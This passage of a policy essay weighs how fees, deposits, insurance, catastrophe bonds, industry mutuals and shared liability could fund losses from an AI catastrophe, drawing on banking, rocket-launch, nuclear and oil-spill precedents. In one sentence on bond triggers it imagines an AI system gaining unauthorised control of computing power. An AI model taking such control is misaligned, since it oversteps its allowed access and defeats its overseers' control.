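Extinction Bounties treats the unaffordable charges as a reason to stop trying to match the expected harm. It proposes a fine of $1 million, far less than even the $82 billion charge for a one-in-a-million risk. But it argues that even a fine of that size would send people into other careers, because they choose a career in AI deliberately, over years of education.

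The fine is larger than it looks because bounty hunters could collect it from each person every day. Nolan reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September. If all of them were liable, the fines would total $5.3 billion a day and use up $131 billion in less than four weeks. Over a year they would total about $1.9 trillion, nearly half of the yearly extinction fee for the whole industry.

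A rich employer could easily cover fines on a few people. If bounty hunters caught 100 researchers once each, reimbursing them all would cost Anthropic $100 million, about half a day's revenue. For the fines to deter researchers, the law would have to forbid reimbursement and enforce that ban against higher salaries and bonuses that served the same purpose.

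## How could fees, deposits and outside insurers share the loss?

A developer, its insurers and its competitors could together cover the first tens of billions of dollars of a loss, and the developer could pay a risk fee for the rest. Other industries already divide large risks in roughly this way. They base the regular charge on the expected loss and size their reserves for a rare, much larger one.

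### How other industries divide the risk

Banks explicitly separate average losses from unusually large ones. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the formulas that the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, uses to decide how much capital a bank needs. Some borrowers default every year, so banks treat the average loss as a cost of doing business and cover it through interest and provisions. They need capital, meaning their owners' money, for years when losses are far above average.

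Suppose a bank lends $1 billion to large companies for a year. Each company has a 1% chance of default, and the bank would lose 45% of its loan to any company that defaulted. The expected loss is $4.5 million. The capital formula is based on a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. About 14% of the companies would default in such a year, and the bank would lose about $63 million. The required capital is that loss minus the expected loss, or about $59 million, which is 13 times the expected loss.

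The Basel Committee chose this strict standard partly to allow for errors in the banks' own estimates. It didn't require banks to hold enough capital to survive losing every loan, because such a loss is so unlikely that preparing for it would waste money. The current rules from the Bank for International Settlements still base capital on losses above the expected level.

Clearing houses, which stand between the buyers and sellers of financial contracts, use collateral in a similar way. If a trader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defaulting, and replacing its trades would then cost $2 million on average, the expected loss is $2,000. But the clearing house might demand $10 million in collateral, called margin, because replacing the trades could cost that much in a bad week. Members also pay into a shared fund for losses that exceed the failed trader's margin.

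The bank standard would work badly for a single all-or-nothing disaster. If a $1 trillion catastrophe had a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year, a rule that excluded anything rarer than 1 in 1,000 would require no capital. If the chance were 1 in 500, the same rule would require the full $1 trillion. Banks avoid this jump because they have thousands of borrowers, whose defaults add up to a fairly smooth range of losses.

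American rules for rocket launches base compulsory insurance on much rarer losses. eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, the online text of these regulations, uses the *maximum probable loss*. For harm to the public, this is the largest loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. For government property, the threshold is 1 in 100,000.

Suppose a launch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 million of damage to the public, a 1 in a million chance of doing $200 million, and a 1 in 20 million chance of doing $2 billion. The maximum probable loss is $200 million, because the $2 billion accident is too unlikely to count. The expected loss is $10,300, so the launch company must buy cover worth about 19,000 times that amount. The FAA, which runs the scheme, warns in its guide *Financial Responsibility* that the maximum probable loss is not the maximum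 possible loss.

The company never has to insure against more than $500 million of harm to the public or $100 million of damage to government property. It can insure less if the world market doesn't offer that much at a reasonable cost. Above the required insurance, federal law provides for the government to pay up to $1.5 billion in claims from the public, adjusted for inflation since 1989. The company may combine a deposit with insurance by choosing a policy under which it pays the first part of any claim itself, but it must then put that money in escrow or show that the money is free to use.

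The cap would almost entirely determine how much insurance an AI developer had to buy. A $1 trillion catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is far above the probability threshold, so the maximum probable loss would be at least $1 trillion, but the developer would have to insure only $500 million of it. Rockets are also easier to assess. The FAA can model where debris might fall, and the insurance for an orbital launch can usually end after about 30 days, whereas people may use an AI model for years.

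Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear liability in the United States, nuclear companies help pay for one another's accidents. According to an old trade article in Oil and Gas Investor, each plant was at the time responsible for the first $300 million of harm to others, and the whole industry shared a further layer of more than $10 billion.

In the nuclear scheme, the government's old indemnity fees were based on a reactor's power output, not its safety. But Trout reports that the industry's specialist insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each premium according to what it finds.

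### The two-tier proposal

The closest precedent for combining liability with a risk fee is a proposal for offshore oil drilling. In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and caused tens of billions of dollars in losses. BP could pay, but the losses would have bankrupted most companies. The law capped damages at $75 million except in cases such as gross negligence, and drillers usually had to show only $10 million to $35 million in financial resources.

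Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, proposed replacing this system with two tiers. In the lower tier, a well's operator would have to prove it could pay for a very large spill, and would be liable for all direct losses up to its financial capacity, even if it had been careful. They suggested a minimum capacity of $20 billion for deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, the size of the fund BP created after the spill. Insurance and promised payments from business partners would count towards this minimum.

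The upper tier covers losses that the company could never pay. *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes* describes it as an annual tax equal to the expected costs in the coming year above the company's capacity. If the capacity is A and there is only one possible disaster, the tax is:

p(L − A)

The company also expects to pay pA through liability, so its total expected payment equals the expected harm, pL. If L can take many values, the regulator would average the excess over A across those values.

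The advantage of the lower tier is that, like ordinary liability, it doesn't require an estimate of p. How much this helps depends on how much of the loss the company can pay:

- An oil well with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50 billion spill has an expected harm of $50 million. With $20 billion in capacity, liability covers $20 million of that and the tax covers $30 million.
- A developer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe has an expected harm of $1 billion. With the same capacity, liability covers $20 million and the tax covers $980 million.

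Liability therefore covers 40% of the expected harm from the well but only 2% from the AI system. In the AI case, the scheme is mostly a risk fee, which is hard to set because the probability is tiny and hard to reduce for precautions that the assessor can't see.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser would hold only one company responsible, although three large companies contributed to the Deepwater Horizon accident. Blame can be impossible to divide even when everyone knows what happened, because if each of three companies could have prevented an accident on its own, each appears fully to blame. Making each pay the full cost would give them all the right incentive, but would collect several times the damage and discourage contractors from taking part. A single responsible operator has a reason to supervise its contractors and can recover money from them under their contracts.

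An AI disaster could involve the developer of a model, a company that built a product with it, a cloud provider and a criminal user. Under the same approach, the developer might be liable for the harm caused by all of them and set the terms on which others use its model. That is harder if the developer has published the model and no longer controls who runs it.

The proposal would also exclude many small drillers. Shavell would object if their wells were worth the risk, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser see no good reason to let companies impose catastrophic losses they can't pay for. A company would be liable even if it had met the government's safety rules.

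### A layered example

Suppose an AI developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $3 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Its expected annual harm is $60 million from the accident and $1 billion from the catastrophe, or $1.06 billion in total. Assuming that courts always make the right party pay, five layers could divide the loss as follows.

| Part of the loss | Who bears it | Chance of a loss | Expected loss per year |
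|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | The developer's deposit | 2.1% | $21 million |
| $1 billion to $3 billion | An outside insurer | 2.1% | $42 million |
| $3 billion to $20 billion | The developer's other assets | 0.1% | $17 million |
| $20 billion to $100 billion | Other AI developers | 0.1% | $80 million |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | Nobody, but the developer pays a risk fee | 0.1% | $900 million |

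At a carrying cost of 8%, the deposit costs the developer $80 million a year. If the insurer charges 8% of its maximum payout, the premium is $160 million. With the $900 million fee, the developer pays about $1.14 billion in a year when nothing goes wrong.

The lower layers work well for the smaller accident. Halving its probability is worth $30 million to society. The developer immediately expects to lose $10 million less from its deposit, even if no regulator notices the improvement. The insurer keeps the remaining $20 million unless it lowers the premium.

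But the lower layers give the developer very little incentive to prevent the catastrophe. Halving its probability is worth $500 million to society. The developer would save $450 million through a lower fee and only about $9 million on its deposit and other assets. If the assessor didn't recognise the improvement, the developer would have almost no reason to make it. Most of the remaining saving would go to the other developers.

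Victims of the smaller accident would receive full compensation, but those of the catastrophe would get $100 billion, or ten cents for each dollar of harm, and only if the other developers could still pay.

### What insurers would charge

Insurers currently offer AI companies far less cover than the $2 billion in this example. According to CSIS, specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI has reportedly been able to get only about $300 million. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

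Trout therefore doubts that a useful market will develop unless the law requires developers to buy insurance. A badly designed requirement could achieve little. If it applied to many companies and many kinds of harm but set the minimum cover at only about $100 million, insurers would probably exclude catastrophes where they could and wait for claims before studying the risk closely. The largest developers would insure themselves through *pure captives*, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

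Trout would prefer to require insurance only from the few developers at the frontier, and only for specified catastrophes, but with cover of about $2 billion or more. The policies could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Pure captives, which are insurers a company owns to cover its own risks, would not count, and the insurer would need a strong financial rating.

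Trout gathered from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of this cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit (the most a policy will pay). Trout expects the supply to fail much beyond $500 million. The table compares this price with others.

| Type of cover | Yearly price as a share of the limit |
|---|---|
| Typical cyber insurance, according to Trout | 0.05% to 0.5% |
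| Typical insurance for technology companies' errors, according to Trout | 0.3% to 3% |
| AI catastrophe insurance, according to Trout | 6% to 10% |
| AI catastrophe bond, estimated by AI Frontiers | 10% to 14% |

At an annual premium of 6% to 10% of coverage, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. The largest developers could easily pay that, but they would still need an insurer willing to sell the policy. Trout would encourage developers to set up their own insurer. If they failed, the government would force existing insurers to share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks that no company wants to cover alone.

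Trout defends forbidding developers to insure themselves, even though a company that passes its risk to somebody else can have less reason to be careful, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Trout argues that competition and overconfidence already distort developers' decisions, and that a captive insurer, which the developer owns, would share its parent's mistakes. An outside insurer could inspect the developer, charge it more or refuse to cover it.

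Studies of pollution insurance give this argument some support. In Trout's review, insurance for small, frequent spills sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance for rare, severe accidents such as leaking storage tanks appeared to reduce harm. But storage tanks are much easier to inspect than AI systems. Trout cites the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who argue that insurers would struggle to price differences between AI developers. Insurers might then base premiums on a developer's size and the industries it serves, which would discourage risky activity in general but do little to reward better safeguards.

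Insurers could still refuse to sell a policy until a developer adopted certain precautions, as some cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. They would also have to anticipate the danger. Trout finds that insurers have priced the risk of nuclear accidents reasonably well despite having few examples, but the September 2001 attacks and the long COVID-19 lockdowns surprised them.

### Catastrophe bonds

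Developers could also buy cover from investors through a *catastrophe bond*. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly fee. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the money pays for the damage. Investors get back whatever is left when the bond ends. Insurers have long used these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

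Money collected in advance is already in place when a disaster happens, whereas an insurer only promises to pay and might go bankrupt if one disaster affected thousands of its customers. This is a realistic concern for AI. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80% of AI systems in use, so one fault could cause many losses at once.

AI Frontiers proposed such bonds for AI in January 2026. It estimated that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year, and that they would demand this amount plus four to six times as much again:

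2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers paid $10 million each, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. The 2% is a guess, since there is no record of AI catastrophes to calculate it from, and the $10 million is the article's estimate of what a developer might plausibly pay.

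Even $500 million would cover 0.05% of a $1 trillion loss. The effect on safety would also be small. If a developer halved its risk, as measured by a safety index, and its yearly price fell by half as a result, it would save $5 million. Halving a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would reduce the expected harm by $500 million, 100 times as much.

The bond also needs a clear trigger. A court award of damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of computing power, would release the money faster but might not match the harm. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments over which developer was responsible, but each developer would then have less to gain from being safe. AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow after a technical failure and having a court decide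 later whether to release it.

If developers wrote their own triggers, the public could not rely on investors to demand a higher return for weak ones. Investors lose money only when the trigger occurs, so they should accept a lower return if the trigger is so narrow that it almost never occurs, even though the bond would protect the public less. Somebody other than the investors has to make sure that the bond pays when people are hurt.

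### Why the price is several times the expected loss

AI Frontiers reports that investors in existing catastrophe bonds have typically wanted to be paid the expected loss plus about two to five times that amount. They ask for more when a risk is new or hard to model, and several of the reasons for this apply strongly to AI.

One reason investors want extra pay is that nobody knows the probability of a loss. Suppose the chance of losing everything is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, so the expected loss is 2%. An investor can reduce the role of luck by buying bonds from many developers. But if the true chance is 3%, it may be 3% for all of them, and owning more bonds doesn't protect the investor from having underestimated it.

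Losses would also come at a bad time for investors. A serious AI disaster would probably cause AI companies' shares to crash, whereas a hurricane in Florida has little effect on the world's stock markets, which is part of the appeal of ordinary catastrophe bonds. If investors would value a dollar three times as much after such a crash as they do now, they need to be paid three times the expected loss to break even by their own valuation. They could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but that also costs money.

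Keeping so much money in reserve is also expensive. Insurers can promise far more than they own because their customers rarely all make claims together. Trout roughly estimates that American property and casualty insurers have promised to pay up to $30 trillion to $45 trillion in total, backed by a surplus of about $1.1 trillion. A catastrophe bond needs a dollar in reserve for every dollar of cover, and an insurer would need nearly as much for AI risks that could all produce claims at once.

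A developer knows more about its system than investors do. Developers that privately expect losses gain the most from buying cover, so investors may assume that any developer offering a bond is riskier than it looks. CSIS considers this lack of information the most basic obstacle to insuring AI, because insurers can't see which models a customer uses or whether its safeguards exist.

Because of these extra charges, a bond's price is no better a guide to the probability than an insurer's quote. AI Frontiers says that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors didn't understand the bonds.

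The extra charges also make insuring the full loss impractical. At a premium of 10% of the limit, $1 trillion of cover would cost $100 billion a year, compared with $1 billion for a risk fee at a probability of 1 in 1,000. Some of the difference is because the 10% price is for smaller, more likely accidents. But a fee can be much cheaper in any case, because the public bears the risk and nobody has to keep $1 trillion ready to pay out.

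### When developers cover one another

A *mutual* is an insurer owned by its customers. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist propose one for frontier AI companies. With their own money at stake, the members would enforce safety standards, review one another's incidents and pay for research together.

Trout expects a mutual to work better than ordinary insurance, partly because most of the success stories about insurers improving safety involve mutuals. Members also understand the technology and could lend engineers to the insurer, as nuclear companies have done. They share the savings from safety research, whereas an ordinary insurer might pay for research and then see a competitor offer its customers a lower price.

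A mutual that was the industry's only insurer could also reduce its claims by keeping the industry's standards low, because under a negligence rule courts often judge a company's care by what is normal in its industry. Trout thinks strict liability would fit better, since the insurer would have to pay for the harm whatever those standards were.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the law would require the others to pay the rest. The proposal is based on the American system of guaranty associations, in which insurers cover the claims of an insurer that has failed. The developers could set up a mutual to prepare for these bills, but they would owe the money even if they didn't.

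In the layered example, the other developers bear the losses between $20 billion and $100 billion. Four developers with equal shares would each owe $20 billion after the catastrophe. Halving the first developer's risk would therefore save each competitor $10 million a year on average. Together they would have reason to spend up to $40 million a year on tools that made the first developer safer, and to complain if it became reckless.

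Friedman would have riskier developers pay a larger share of the bill. The suggested risk formula might use a developer's computing power, model parameter count and AI revenue. These are easy to measure, but a developer could double its spending on safeguards without changing any of them, so the formula would repeat the mistake of the old nuclear fees.

The arrangement could also make the first developer less careful, since others would pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main solution is to make that developer exhaust its own money before the others pay, so that it would lose everything it owns in a catastrophe, as it would under ordinary liability. Friedman notes that bankruptcy might be harmful if the company was close to an important safety advance or if a less responsible rival could buy its technology. A lower threshold would avoid bankruptcy by having the others start paying before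 the company ran out of money, and the company could repay them over time.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser reject shared liability for oil spills because they want one company in charge. An oil company can dismiss a careless contractor, whereas an AI developer can only respond to a careless competitor by offering help, applying pressure or supporting stricter rules. Close cooperation between developers could also break competition law, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption for safety agreements.

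The nuclear industry offers ambiguous evidence on whether shared liability makes competitors watch one another. Oil and Gas Investor says shared losses led to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. But Congress introduced shared payments in 1975, and the industry founded the institute only in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident may have mattered more than the shared liability.

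Shared liability is also weakest when a disaster damages the whole industry. After a $1 trillion catastrophe, investors might abandon every AI developer, and governments might ban their products. Some of the companies that owed victims money would probably be unable to pay.

### The layer that no private party covers

Nobody in the private sector could cover a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and nobody has offered to. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of $1.1 trillion, which would barely cover one loss at the top of that range, and they need that money for hurricanes, fires and every other claim. Trout and colleagues think AI policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate. For the most extreme risks, they expect developers to need a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds and government support.

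The government could promise to pay claims above a certain amount. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a scheme like the one for nuclear power, introduced in stages. Trout's 2024 indemnity programme would offer similar support and charge developers for it in advance. Without such a charge, a government promise would make the judgment-proof problem worse, because developers would have even less reason to buy cover or reduce the risk.

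A risk fee charges a developer for imposing a risk but does not by itself compensate victims. The government could save the revenue for them, but the fund would grow slowly. At $900 million a year, the developer in the example would need 1,000 years to pay in the $900 billion that its top layer could cost. If the catastrophe happened after 20 years, the fund would hold $18 billion before interest, or two cents for each dollar of harm in that layer.

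The government would have to borrow the rest, and taxpayers, many of them victims of the same disaster, would eventually repay it. Unless the law or a treaty gave them a claim, people in other countries might receive nothing, even if they suffered most of the harm.

Earmarking the revenue for victims would not make the fee a better deterrent. The US oil spill fund, for example, gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout considers such funds the worst kind of insurance for encouraging safety, because a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. They make sense only alongside strict regulation.

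The government could instead spend the fee on preventing catastrophes, for example through safety research or better defences against pandemics. That would leave less money for victims if prevention failed. For a disaster that kills everyone, the revenue could help only if the government spent it beforehand.
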